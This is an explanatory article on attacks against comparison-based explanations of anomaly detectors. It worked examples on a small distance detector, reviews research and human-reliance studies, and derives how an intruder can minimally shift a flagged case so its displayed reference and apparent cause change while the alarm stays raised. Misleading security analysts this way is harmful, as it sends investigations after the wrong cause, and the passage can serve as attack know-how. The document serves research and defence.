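# Attacks on nearest-neighbour and counterfactual explanations of anomalies

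## How an anomaly is explained by comparison with normal cases

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that do not fit the pattern of the rest, such as a payment unlike a customer's other payments, a vibration that a healthy machine does not produce, or an account that suddenly sends far more data than before. Banks, factories, hospitals and security teams use it where failures and frauds are too rare and varied to collect the labelled examples that an ordinary classifier needs. An anomaly detector learns or stores what normal cases look like. It gives each new case a number, called the anomaly score, and flags the case if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. The decision, flagged or normal, is called the verdict.

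An alarm is hard to act on without an explanation. *PUPAE* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an oil refinery, where an alarm might require a hydraulic engineer or an intern with a fresh sensor battery. Some explanation methods rank the features of a case by their influence on the score. Others compare the flagged case with a normal one, the reference, and show the difference between the two, the contrast. The reference can be a real case from a store of normal ones, the reference pool. It can also be a counterfactual, an altered version of the flagged case that the detector would classify as normal. The distance between the counterfactual and the original case is the counterfactual distance. Anyone who can influence the reference can change what an alarm seems to mean without turning it off.

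Der and colleagues interviewed experts and read their literature, and found that specialists in many fields already explain anomalies with the same template: the anomaly would be like normal pattern A, except for corruption B. In one heart recording, the flagged stretch was 15.3 units from its nearest normal neighbour under ordinary distance, but only 2.3 units away when the comparison allowed local shifts in timing. The beats therefore had a normal shape but abnormal timing, and a cardiologist confirmed a known type of arrhythmia. The choice of A matters as much as B. Der and colleagues give two explanations of another anomaly, which without its opening spike would look like Monday 25 December 2023 or like Monday 4 December 2023. Both explanations identify the same spike, but the first comparison suggests a holiday and the second an ordinary working day.

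### A small detector to work with

The simplest detector of this kind stores normal cases and measures how far a new case lies from the nearest of them. Suppose a company monitors its accounts by two features, outbound traffic and login time, both standardised so that one unit is one standard deviation. The pool holds three normal cases: (2, 1), (1.8, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.3). The score of a case x is its straight-line distance to the nearest pool case,

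s(x) = min ‖x − p‖ over all p in the pool,

and the threshold is 3.5.

Suppose a new account is at (8, 1). Its distances to the three stored cases are 6.00, 6.20 and 5.81. The detector flags it with a score of 5.81, its distance to the nearest stored case, (2.2, 1.3), which becomes the reference. The contrast, case minus reference, is (5.8, −0.3). Traffic is far above normal and login time hardly differs, so an analyst would take traffic to be the reason for the flag.

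Real use requires far more than three stored cases, but the same rule is used in practice. Der and colleagues apply it to recordings of insect feeding. In their data, the distance from a normal pattern to its nearest neighbour averages 2.105, with a standard deviation of 0.114. They treat a pattern as anomalous if it is further than 2.448 (the mean plus three standard deviations) from every stored pattern. They describe this as essentially equivalent to Matrix Profile, one of the strongest methods for time series. Some image detectors for factory inspection apply much the same rule to stored features of image patches.

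### The nearest normal case

Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, used the nearest normal case to explain anomalies in a large deployment. Sipple trains a neural network to distinguish the observed readings of a group of devices from artificial points drawn uniformly from a slightly larger box around those readings. Unlike an anomaly score, the network's output F(x) is close to 1 for normal readings and close to 0 for anomalous ones.

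To explain a flagged reading x, Sipple first collects the training points to which the network gives at least 1 − ε, with ε a small tolerance such as 0.01. These form the reference pool. The reference r is the pool member closest to x in Euclidean distance, after normalisation of all features. A technique called integrated gradients then divides the blame among the features. It moves in a straight line from x to r, adds up how steeply F responds to each feature along the way, and multiplies by the total change in that feature:

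bᵢ = (rᵢ − xᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x + α(r − x)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

The blames sum to F(r) − F(x), which is close to 1 for a clear anomaly. The technician sees the blames alongside the values of r, which are the values expected from a normal device.

The same calculation splits the small detector's distance score of 5.81 into 5.79 for traffic and 0.02 for login time. Euclidean distance rises at a constant rate along a straight line from the reference, so each feature's share of the score is its squared difference divided by the sum of squares, which for traffic is 33.64 out of 33.73. Each share therefore depends on the reference r as well as on the flagged case.

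Sipple takes the nearest reference because a device can have more than one normal mode. A thermostat may run in an economy mode at night and a comfort mode by day, and a fault in economy mode is best compared with normal economy readings. The system monitored over 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 office buildings, and more than 44% of the device-level anomalies led to a call to a technician. This is decent evidence that the flags were useful, but it does not separate the value of the explanations from the value of the detector. The reference pool is drawn from whatever readings the devices reported. Sipple expects a few unlabelled anomalies among them, and the network's own confidence is the only filter that keeps these out of the pool.

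Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, generalise the procedure to any differentiable detector. Their method selects a set of normal cases, finds the one nearest to the anomaly under a chosen distance, and distributes the blame along a chosen path between the two. They cluster the normal data before sampling from it, because otherwise a common mode of operation can leave a rare one out of the sample. To test the method, they had expert technicians mark the features that mattered for diagnosis in two real failures, a faulty temperature sensor in a ventilation unit and a loss of fuel pressure in an aircraft engine. The method's blame was closer to the technicians' marks than that of two common alternatives, SHAP and LIME.

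Sipple and Youssef's own analysis reveals a weakness that attackers can use. They prove that two references at the same distance from the anomaly, with the same classification score, give nearly the same blame if they lie close to each other. This guarantee doesn't hold if the references belong to different modes. They illustrate this with an anomaly that is equally distant from normal points in two modes. All the blame falls on the second feature with one reference and on the first feature with the other, and they accept both attributions as valid. A technician would then see whichever attribution came from the nearer reference, even if the difference in distance were tiny.

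### The nearest case with the other verdict

A similar method explains the decisions of classifiers. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) starts from the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest stored case that the model puts in the other class. In its standard example, a 39-year-old with an income of $32,000 is refused a loan, and the explanation is that the same person would be accepted with $8,000 more income.

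NICE measures the distance between two cases as a sum over their features. A categorical feature contributes 0 if the cases agree and 1 if they differ, and a numerical feature contributes |a − b| divided by the range of that feature. The neighbour must also be a case that the model classifies correctly. For each feature on which the original case and the neighbour differ, the algorithm makes a hybrid by copying that one value from the neighbour into the original case. It keeps the hybrid with the highest reward and repeats the process from there, copying one more value each time, until the class changes. The resulting hybrid is the counterfactual. The search cannot fail, because copying all the differing values produces the neighbour itself.

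On the small detector, the pool contains only normal cases, so the nearest unlike neighbour of a flagged case is the nearest normal case. Here that neighbour is (2.2, 1.3), and there are two hybrids to try. Copying its login time into the flagged case gives (8, 1.3), which still scores 5.8. Copying its traffic instead gives (2.2, 1), which scores 0.2 and passes as normal. The algorithm stops there with a contrast of (5.8, 0), which leaves out the small difference in login time.

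The result depends on the choice of reward and distance measure, neither of which is visible to someone reading the explanation. Brughmans and colleagues offer versions of NICE that favour few changed features, a short distance, or closeness to realistic data, and their comparison on 40 datasets shows a trade-off between realism and the other two. The distance measure can change which normal case is nearest. With NICE's own formula and feature ranges taken from the pool, the nearest normal case to (8, 1) is (2, 1), at a distance of 15.0, rather than (2.2, 1.3), at 15.1, so the contrast becomes (6, 0). Here the change makes no difference to an analyst, since traffic remains the reason.

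### The optimised counterfactual

A third method does without stored references. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, give the usual definition: the counterfactual of x is the closest input x′ for which the model's output differs. Searching for it directly is awkward, so many methods replace the condition with a penalty, an approach that Brughmans and colleagues trace to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in 2017. They minimise

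λ · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′),

where ℓ is large as long as the model gives the wrong output, d is the distance from the original case, and λ sets the balance between them. The search usually starts at x and follows the gradient downhill. For tree ensembles and other models without gradients, Brughmans and colleagues note, the numerical substitute is slow.

For a detector, ℓ can be the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. From the earlier case (8, 1), each unit of movement towards (2.2, 1.3) lowers the score by one and raises the distance by one. With λ below 1, moving increases the objective, so the search stays at (8, 1). With λ above 1, moving reduces the objective until the score reaches 3.5, at about (5.70, 1.12). The counterfactual distance is 2.31 and the contrast is (2.30, −0.12). The contrast points in the same direction as before but is less than half as long, because the search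 stops at the edge of the normal region before reaching an observed case. No stored case is closer than 3.5 units to this reference. Counterfactuals so close to the boundary also tend to be fragile. Brughmans and colleagues cite earlier work in which a retrained model may no longer give them the desired class.

The method needs some adaptation for anomaly detectors. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) adapts it to autoencoders, networks that compress a signal and rebuild it. The loss includes the anomaly score directly, and the threshold is the mean score on validation data plus k standard deviations. A separate module first selects the features that look relevant, and the optimiser sets the gradients of all other features to zero. This keeps the explanation short, but a feature the module leaves out can never appear in it, even if that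 feature contributed to the anomaly being flagged.

*DCFO* (2025) covers Local Outlier Factor, a widely used detector that compares the density of data around a case with the density around its neighbours. The set of neighbours changes abruptly as a case moves, which causes problems for gradient methods, so *DCFO* divides the data space into regions before starting the gradient search.

Stoica and colleagues use the counterfactual distance itself as the anomaly score. Their detector looks for inputs unlike anything in a classifier's training data. It computes a counterfactual for every other class, averages the distances, and divides by the distance to the mean of the training set. Unfamiliar inputs tend to lie near the classifier's boundaries, so a low score suggests an anomaly. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, the method ranked an unfamiliar image as more anomalous than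 a familiar one about 97% of the time. The explanation and the score come from the same counterfactuals, so a manipulation that moves them far enough also changes the score, which makes this design less convenient for an attacker than the others.

### Generated normal versions

Gradient search over raw pixels tends to produce faint noise that no human would recognise as a change, so for images researchers train a network to produce the reference. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, define a counterfactual of an anomalous image x as an image x̄ with an anomaly score near zero and with ‖x̄ − x‖₁ ≤ ε, that is, with a small total change across the pixels. Their generator takes the image, a target score and a concept number, since an image can often become normal in more than one way. During training, several losses pull on it at once:

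- a second network tries to tell its output from real data, which forces realism;
- a penalty grows with the gap between the detector's score for the output and the target score;
- the generator must return an image unchanged if the image already has the target score, and must be able to undo any change it makes, which keeps changes small;
- a further network must be able to recognise the concept number from the result, which keeps the versions distinct.

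A flagged image is explained by generating versions of it with a target anomaly score of zero. In one experiment, the normal images were the digit one in any colour and any digit in cyan. With the best of three detectors, each anomaly had two correct versions: a one in the original colour and the original digit in cyan. The two versions explain the flag differently, the first by the digit and the second by the colour. With a second detector, some versions changed both digit and colour, although changing one would have been enough.

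Liznerski and colleagues checked whether the detector scores these images as normal. They measured how often it gives a generated image a higher anomaly score than a real normal one; 50% would mean that the scores do not distinguish the two. On CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, with a single normal class, the figures for the three detectors were between 47.5% and 54.6%. On handwritten digits they were between 72.0% and 80.8%, so many of those references were still somewhat anomalous by the detector's own measure. A low score also does not guarantee a sensible picture. When ships were the normal class, two of the detectors gave low scores to images in which the background had changed and the original object was often still there. This exposed a weakness in those detectors, which relied on the background. It also means that "normal" in such an explanation refers to what the detector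 scores as normal, which can differ from what a person would call normal.

Categorical data need another approach, because a port or product code can't be changed by a small amount. *Framing Algorithmic Recourse for Anomaly Detection* (Datta, Chen and Ramakrishnan, 2022) applies a method called CARAT to shipping records. CARAT first estimates how likely each entry is given the rest of the record, and marks those with a likelihood below 0.5. For each marked entry, it finds substitutes that usually occur with the remaining entries. It then builds all combinations of these substitutes, has the detector score the resulting records, and keeps the K least anomalous. One flagged record contained a code for steel products that neither the buyer nor the shipper had traded before. CARAT proposed codes for similar metal goods, several of which the buyer did trade.

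Datta and colleagues made anomalies by corrupting records, so they knew which entries were faulty. On five datasets, CARAT's average accuracy in changing those entries and leaving the others alone was between 0.92 and 0.98, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for an optimisation method designed for numerical data. The evidence that its counterfactuals are normal is weaker. A threshold between normal and anomalous is hard to set for such data, so Datta and colleagues count a counterfactual as correct if it ranks as less anomalous than the original. On the corrupted records, 84% to 98% of CARAT's counterfactuals passed this test, but on the records that two detectors ranked as most anomalous, only 46% to 77% did. In such cases, many of the counterfactuals CARAT would show an analyst are no improvement on the flagged record, and even those that pass may not be normal.

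### What an attack is, and who can carry it out

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes the basic attack on an explanation as a manipulation that changes the explanation but leaves the model's prediction about the same. In anomaly detection, such an attack changes the comparison with normal cases while the detector's verdict stays the same. Changing the verdict, for example so that an intruder raises no alarm, is an attack on the detector itself, which is a different and much better studied problem.

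Not every change in the contrast should count as a serious attack. Changing it from (5.8, −0.3) to (6, 0) does not change the analyst's conclusion. Sipple and Youssef treat two attributions as equivalent if an expert would draw the same diagnosis from both. They did not devise this criterion for attacks, but it is useful here. An attack is serious if it changes the diagnosis, for example by making login time the dominant entry while the account remains flagged.

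What an attacker can do depends on access, and four positions cover the published attacks well enough.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Party whose case the detector flags | The case itself | The values 8 and 1 |
| Data supplier | Cases that enter the pool or the training data | A fourth stored case |
| Model owner | The detector | The score formula |
| Explanation provider | The method, the distance, the reference on display | Which stored case appears beside (8, 1) |

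Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks by whether they change the data, the model or the explanation. The table splits attacks on the data into two groups because the flagged party and the data supplier face different obstacles. An intruder controls a single case and cannot change it so much that the intrusion fails, but it may be enough if the alarm looks like odd working hours and goes to the bottom of the queue. A data supplier does not need to change the flagged case. In Sipple's buildings, every monitored device supplies data because the models retrain regularly on a sliding window of recent readings.

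The model owner and the explanation provider usually have a different audience in mind, which may be a customer, a court, or an auditor (an outside party that checks a model or its explanations). A model owner has to keep verdicts stable across all cases, or somebody will notice. The explanation provider has the easiest position, because choosing another reference cannot affect the verdict. In practice, one company often holds both roles.

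Very little of the evidence concerns anomaly detectors directly. A few searches in December 2026 found no published experiment that starts from a case flagged by a detector, attacks its comparison-based explanation while keeping the verdict the same, and measures how much the displayed contrast changes. The searches were not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist. Baniecki and Biecek's survey also suggests that such work is rare. It lists 25 works on attacks, most of them against feature rankings. Two involve counterfactuals, both for classifiers, and one of those uses the counterfactuals to find out who was in the training data rather than falsifying them.

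The closest work to an attack on this kind of explanation is in security research. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, attacked explanations without access to the model's internals, and Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, did the same for phishing, malware and intrusion detection. The survey's entry for Kuppa and Le-Khac includes network-traffic data and a type of generative model common in anomaly detection, so an anomaly detector may well have been among the targets. But the explanations in both papers were feature rankings, which have no reference case for an attacker to swap.

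Most of the relevant experiments used classifiers, and how far their results apply to anomaly detectors is a matter of judgement. Sipple regards anomaly detection as fundamentally a binary classification task. On that view the mechanisms should transfer, because a detector with a threshold also has a boundary where a counterfactual search can go wrong in the same ways. A success rate from a credit classifier is therefore a reason to test an intrusion detector, but it is a poor estimate of the result. *DCFO* notes that the extreme imbalance between normal and anomalous cases makes counterfactuals difficult to find, and a flagged case can lie much further from all stored data than a refused loan application does.

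## How a wrong reference produces a misleading contrast

A contrast is the case minus the reference, and the subtraction is correct even when the reference is wrong. In the small detector, the nearest stored case to the account at (8, 1) is (2.2, 1.3). The contrast is (5.8, −0.3), so the analyst looks into traffic. Suppose the display shows (7, 5) instead, perhaps a backup server that sends a lot of data late at night. The contrast becomes (1, −4). Traffic now looks almost ordinary and the login looks four standard deviations too early, so the analyst starts asking who was at work at that hour. The account has not changed, and the difference between the two contrasts, (4.8, 3.7), is exactly the difference between the two references.

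The analyst, not the subtraction, names a cause, by reading the largest entry as the reason for the alarm. Sipple and Youssef separate these steps, so that an algorithm produces the explanation and an expert then maps it to a known fault. They recommend comparison with a normal case because people classify new things by comparing them with remembered examples, and understand an event better when they can compare it with what might have happened instead. That is a good reason to use references, and probably also why people easily believe a wrong one.

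### Integrated gradients work with any reference

Plain subtraction leaves out how strongly the detector responds to each feature. Integrated gradients, the method Sipple used for building equipment, includes this. A feature's share is its change from the reference r to the case x, multiplied by the average slope of the anomaly score s in that feature along the straight line from r to x. The shares add up to s(x) − s(r).

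*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls this a sum rule; many other papers call it completeness. Checking it is a useful test of the numerical integration, because too few steps along the line can make the sum wrong. But the rule holds for every reference r, so the check can't detect a bad one.

The score s(u, v) = uv gives a flagged case at (4, 4) a score of 16. Along the straight line from the reference (0, 4) to the case, only u changes. The slope in u is v, which stays at 4, so u's share of the score is 4 × 4 = 16 and v's is 0. With the reference (4, 0), the shares are reversed. Both references score 0 and lie 4 units from the case, and both sets of shares add up to 16. Since the score is symmetric in u and v, only the choice of reference determines which variable gets the full share.

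For a general reference (p, q), the shares are (4 − p)(4 + q)/2 for u and (4 − q)(4 + p)/2 for v. The reference (0, 0) gives each feature 8. The reference (8, 0), which also scores 0, gives u −8 and v 24, as if u were lowering the score.

Taking the nearest reference doesn't help, since a tiny shift can determine whether (0, 4) or (4, 0) is nearer. Sipple and Youssef also require proportionality, meaning that a feature with more influence on the score along the path must get more blame. They prove that integrated gradients have this property, but it holds for any reference, so it doesn't help choose one.

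Image classification researchers call this problem baseline dependence. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) note in *FRInGe* that an all-zero image and an image of noise, both common stand-ins for "no information", can lead to qualitatively different explanations. One remedy they describe is averaging over many references drawn from the data. In the example, weighting (0, 4) and (4, 0) equally would give u and v 8 each. An average is harder to shift than a single reference, but someone still chooses which references to include.

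Martino and Tschiatschek's method uses no reference image. It changes the original image step by step so that the classifier's output moves towards equal probabilities for all classes, and it computes the shares along that path. On six ImageNet classifiers, it clearly improved one quality score and was competitive on the others. The method doesn't carry over easily to anomaly detection, because an analyst wants a comparison with normal cases and an undecided classifier doesn't provide one.

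### When the attribution ignores the anomaly

Idé and Abe raise the more basic objection that the results of common attribution methods can be completely unaffected by the anomaly. They study regression models, which predict a quantity y from inputs x. An anomaly is a large gap between the prediction f(x) and the observed y. Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use as twice the number of floors in use. With three floors in use, the prediction is 6, but the meter reads 10. Integrated gradients, with zero floors as the reference, attribute 6 to the number of floors. The attribution would be the same if the meter read 6 and there were no anomaly.

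Explaining the gap f(x) − y instead of f(x) doesn't help, because y has no effect on the slopes in x. Idé and Abe prove that y also drops out of SHAP's Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the possible combinations of the other features. They prove the same for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, because y only shifts that model's intercept.

The proofs of this result require the gap to be a plain difference. If the method explains the squared gap instead, the slopes depend on y again. The result also does not apply to Sipple's detector, where the method explains the normality score itself. Where it does apply, an analyst can get a tidy list of shares that would have been identical on a normal day.

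Idé and Abe's own method, likelihood compensation, looks for a nearby change δ in the inputs that makes the observed y as likely as possible under the model. For the building, δ is 2, since a reading of 10 would be normal with five floors in use. If the meter reads 6, δ is 0. This is effectively a counterfactual. The method computes its reference from the model and the observation, so an attacker has no stored case to replace but can still target the model.

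### Kinds of misleading contrast

The survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests distinguishing between direct and indirect misleading. An explanation misleads directly if it recommends changing the wrong feature, or the right one in the wrong direction. It misleads indirectly if the user draws false conclusions from it about other features. A finer division is useful for contrasts, and the table gives an example of each of its kinds on the small detector, next to the contrast that the nearest stored case would have given.

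| Kind | Flagged case | Reference on display | Contrast on display | Contrast with nearest stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | (8, 1) | (7, 5) | (1, −4) | (5.8, −0.3) |
| Understated deviation | (8, 1) | (7, 1) | (1, 0) | (5.8, −0.3) |
| Overstated or impossible remedy | (8, 1) | (−1, 1) | (9, 0) | (5.8, −0.3) |
| Hidden feature | (5, 5) | (2.2, 4.7) | (2.8, 0.3) | (2.8, 3.7) |

If the contrast shows the wrong cause, the analyst investigates login times while the account keeps sending data. A contrast that shows the right feature but understates the deviation makes the alarm look minor enough to wait. This can happen without an attacker, as it did with many of the digits Liznerski and colleagues generated.

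An overstated remedy matters most to people who have to act on the explanation, such as a loan applicant who needs $8,000 more income but sees a much larger figure. The remedy in the table is a 9-unit fall in traffic, although a move of 2.31 would clear the alarm. The remedy may also be impossible. Traffic data are often so skewed that the mean is less than one standard deviation above zero, so a standardised value of −1 would mean a negative amount of data.

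A hidden feature is probably the hardest of these to notice. The account at (5, 5) is unusual mainly for its login time, but the reference has almost the same login time, so the subtraction removes that feature from the contrast. The remaining entry, for traffic, is correct.

Running the references through the detector exposes some of these. With the original pool, (7, 5) scores 6.06 and (7, 1) scores 4.81, so the detector would flag both. But (−1, 1) scores 2.81 and (2.2, 4.7) scores 3.4, both below the threshold of 3.5. A reference that counts as normal can therefore still hide a feature or overstate the remedy. It can also suggest a wrong cause if (7, 5) is in the pool. The account at (8, 1) would then score 4.12, so the detector would still flag it.

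Whether a user notices the wrong reference also depends on what they know. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) set out the cases in which a model's decision is right but its explanation differs from the one a human would give. They argue that an attacker has to adapt to the user's expertise and to the purpose of the explanation. Their framework is conceptual and they did not test it on users, but the point seems right. An analyst who knows both machines would wonder why a backup server appears next to an office account, while one who knows neither would probably check the login times.

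### Measuring the damage

A simple measure of damage is the overlap of top features, which is the number of features among the k largest both before and after the manipulation, divided by k. With k = 1, the overlap is 0 for the wrong cause and the hidden feature in the table. It is 1, the maximum, for the understated deviation and the overstated remedy, because traffic remains the top feature in both cases.

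The change in counterfactual distance covers those two. The closest counterfactual for (8, 1) is 2.31 away and the overstated one is 9 away, so the apparent effort is 3.9 times as large. But this measure can miss a wrong cause, as in the uv example, where the two references are equally far from the case but point to different features. A study that reports only one of these measures can easily overlook a serious attack.

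Neither measure shows whether the original explanation was right, because that requires knowing the cause. In Sipple and Youssef's test, each of the n features that technicians marked gets a weight of 1/n, and the rest get 0. The error is the mean absolute difference between these weights and the method's blame across all features. If u is the known cause in the uv example, and the blame is scaled to add up to 1, the error is 0 from (0, 4) and 1 from (4, 0). The error is harder to interpret when there are more features. In Sipple and Youssef's ventilation data, which have 12, putting all the blame on one wrong feature when there is a single true cause gives an error of only 0.17.

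Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check in security, in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. Analysts at a university security centre in Estonia named five features they use to decide whether an intrusion alert is important. Kalakoti and colleagues compared this list with attributions for a neural network trained on alerts from the same centre, and found strong agreement. But the list is the same for every alert, so an explanation that attributes a particular alert to the wrong one of the five features would still agree with it.

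A known cause can also be the wrong reference for judging an explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that an accurate model may rely on something other than the intended feature. A faithful explanation of such a model would differ from the known cause and score badly.

Explanations in ordinary language need a different approach. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, check them claim by claim. They study the texts that vision-language models write about photographs of manufactured products. A small language model reads each text and extracts what it claims about three things: whether the product is defective, what type of defect it has, and where the defect is on a 3 × 3 grid. A fixed rule compares these claims with the dataset's annotations and gives two scores, both of which are 0 if the verdict is wrong. For a defective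 product with the right verdict:

- faithfulness is 1 without false details, 0.5 with one and 0.25 with two;
- completeness is 0.5 for the verdict, plus 0.25 for each correct detail.

A text that puts the right defect in the wrong place scores 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.75 for completeness. A text that only calls the product defective scores 1 for faithfulness and 0.5 for completeness, so the omission lowers only the completeness score.

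Two experts rated a sample of the texts by hand. The automatic faithfulness score had a rank correlation of about 0.94 with their ratings and the completeness score 0.83 to 0.89, compared with only about 0.2 for BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. This is good evidence that the method measures what experts look for. Over 11,586 explanations, models built for anomaly detection averaged 0.50 for faithfulness and general-purpose models 0.44, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages include wrong verdicts, so they don't measure how often a correct alarm comes with a false explanation. The method also doesn't check claims about what a normal product looks like, so a text can contrast the anomaly with a wrong description of the normal product and still get full marks.

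### How people act on wrong examples

Searches in December 2026 found no controlled study in which anomaly analysts worked with a wrong reference. The closest experiments are about identifying birds.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people tried to identify the bird species in 12 photographs. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on six of the photographs. For 67 participants, the explanation was the three most similar training photographs, without species names. Morrison and colleagues counted these examples as correct if all three showed the predicted species, and as incorrect if at least two did not.

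Non-experts' final answers were right 49.3% of the time when the examples were correct and 36.7% of the time when they were incorrect. Only 25 non-experts saw examples, so these figures are rough. Much of the harm came from non-experts rejecting correct advice. When a non-expert's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, incorrect examples lowered the rate of switching to the AI's answer by 26 percentage points. Similarly, an odd-looking reference could lead an analyst to dismiss a genuine alarm from an anomaly detector.

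Experts had trouble with the opposite combination, in which the AI was wrong but its examples fit its prediction. When they had named the bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their answer only 29% of the time if the examples fit the AI's prediction, compared with 57% if they didn't. An attacker who wants to mislead experts would therefore probably do better with a plausible reference, even if a stranger one would distort the contrast more.

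Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found a similar effect with 274 participants, mostly students and crowd workers. The task again used 12 birds, and the AI was right on seven. Participants whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 88.8% of the time with no explanation, 79.3% when they saw the two nearest training photographs, and 72.7% when those photographs also had the important pixels highlighted. Taken together, the two example groups differed significantly from the group with no explanation, in an analysis that Casolin and colleagues describe as exploratory. Final accuracy was much the same in all groups. Nobody had tampered with the examples, so the study shows how persuasive real neighbours are but did not test false ones.

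Examples can also protect people if they come with enough information. In a think-aloud study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants could see whether the AI had been right on two similar cases. Most were eager to reject its prediction when it had been wrong on both, and many of their correct decisions to overrule it came in this situation. Whoever picks the neighbours decides whether the user gets that warning.

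The evidence for counterfactuals is thinner. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four randomly assigned groups, who saw no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the range led to significantly better understanding and more trust than no explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. Counterfactuals helped people predict an app's decisions in one experiment. In another, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's knowledge of the subject, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

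In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people gave counterfactual explanations a mean trust rating of 26.15, against 20.21 for causal explanations, a large difference. An attacker would benefit if people trust counterfactuals more than they learn from them, but none of these results comes from a falsified counterfactual.

One experiment did use explanations designed to mislead, though they described a whole model rather than comparing cases. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged a model meant to assist with bail decisions. Misleading explanations led them to trust a model that users found untrustworthy once they saw how it worked. Their trust depended most on whether the explanation included race and gender, so this is another case of a hidden feature changing people's judgement.

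Baer and colleagues tested how wrong an explanation has to be before it does harm. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series, each shown with a highlight on the stretch that supposedly decided the classification. The highlight overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback. They did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A manipulation that halves the overlap may therefore do little more harm than a milder one. Participants' own ratings were related to how well they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to detect tampering.

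## Small changes to the flagged case that switch its reference

Whoever is behind a flagged case can change only that case, but a slight change in their behaviour may make a different stored case the nearest one.

### The switching distance

Suppose a flagged case x lies at distance d₁ from its nearest reference r₁ and at a larger distance d₂ from another reference r₂. After a shift δ, the two references are equally near if

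‖x + δ − r₁‖² = ‖x + δ − r₂‖².

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling ‖δ‖² leaves

2 δ · (r₂ − r₁) = d₂² − d₁².

Only the part of δ that points from r₁ towards r₂ counts. The smallest shift therefore goes exactly in that direction, and its length is

(d₂² − d₁²) / (2‖r₁ − r₂‖).

The switching distance is the distance from x to the plane halfway between the two references. Moving x past that plane makes r₂ the nearer reference.

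In the small detector's original pool, switching the reference is difficult and harmless. The smallest shift of the flagged case (8, 1) that causes a switch is 3.15, and it replaces (2.2, 1.3) with (2, 1). The contrast then jumps by only 0.36, the distance between the two references.

For this calculation only, we add a fourth normal case at (8, −6), which might be a scheduled job that sends a lot of data very early in the morning. Its distance from the flagged account is 7, so the switching distance is (49 − 33.73) / (2 × 9.32), or about 0.82. The table shows this shift and two others that change only one feature.

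| Change to the account | Length of shift | New position | New contrast | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shift | 0.82 | (8.51, 0.36) | (0.5, 6.4) | 6.38 |
| Login time only | 1.05 | (8, −0.05) | (0, 6.0) | 5.95 |
| Traffic only | 1.32 | (9.32, 1) | (1.3, 7) | 7.12 |

The original contrast was (5.8, −0.3), which pointed to traffic. After any of these shifts, login time is the dominant entry, although the account's actual login time is close to average. The detector still flags the account and gives it a higher score than before. An intruder can remove traffic from the contrast entirely by shifting only the login time by about one standard deviation.

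An attacker who moves the account straight towards the new reference, which is directly below it, also gets the login-only row. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, show that even when a classifier uses one neighbour, moving in a straight line can be worse than the best shift by an arbitrarily large factor. An estimate of robustness based on straight lines can therefore be much too optimistic. Their result contradicts *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019), which describes the straight line as optimal in the one-neighbour case.

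Wang and colleagues also note that if other stored cases lie in between, crossing the halfway plane may not make r₂ the nearest case in the whole pool, and the attacker then has to go further. They find the exact distance by solving a quadratic programme, which takes polynomial time for one neighbour. The smallest shift that displaces r₁, whichever case replaces it, is easier to find. It equals the smallest switching distance over the rest of the pool, because the halfway planes between r₁ and the other cases bound the region in which r₁ is nearest.

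The attacker needs to know roughly where the stored cases lie. In most of the experiments below, the attacker has full access to the model, which an intruder would rarely have.

### Why the reference must jump somewhere

A different distance measure or a better selection rule would move the borders where the reference switches, but it couldn't remove them. If a rule picks one reference from a finite pool and returns different references for two flagged cases, the reference must change somewhere along any continuous path of flagged cases between them. Because the pool is finite, each change is a jump, and the contrast jumps by the distance between the old and new references, however small the change to the flagged case. A rule avoids this only if it always returns the same reference, or if its reference differs only between groups of flagged cases that no such path connects.

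Borders also remain when the explanation shows k neighbours. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes the standard result that the space divides into convex regions, one for each possible set of k neighbours. The displayed set changes only when the case crosses a border between regions. But crossing an ordinary border replaces only one of the k neighbours, so a larger set changes more gradually.

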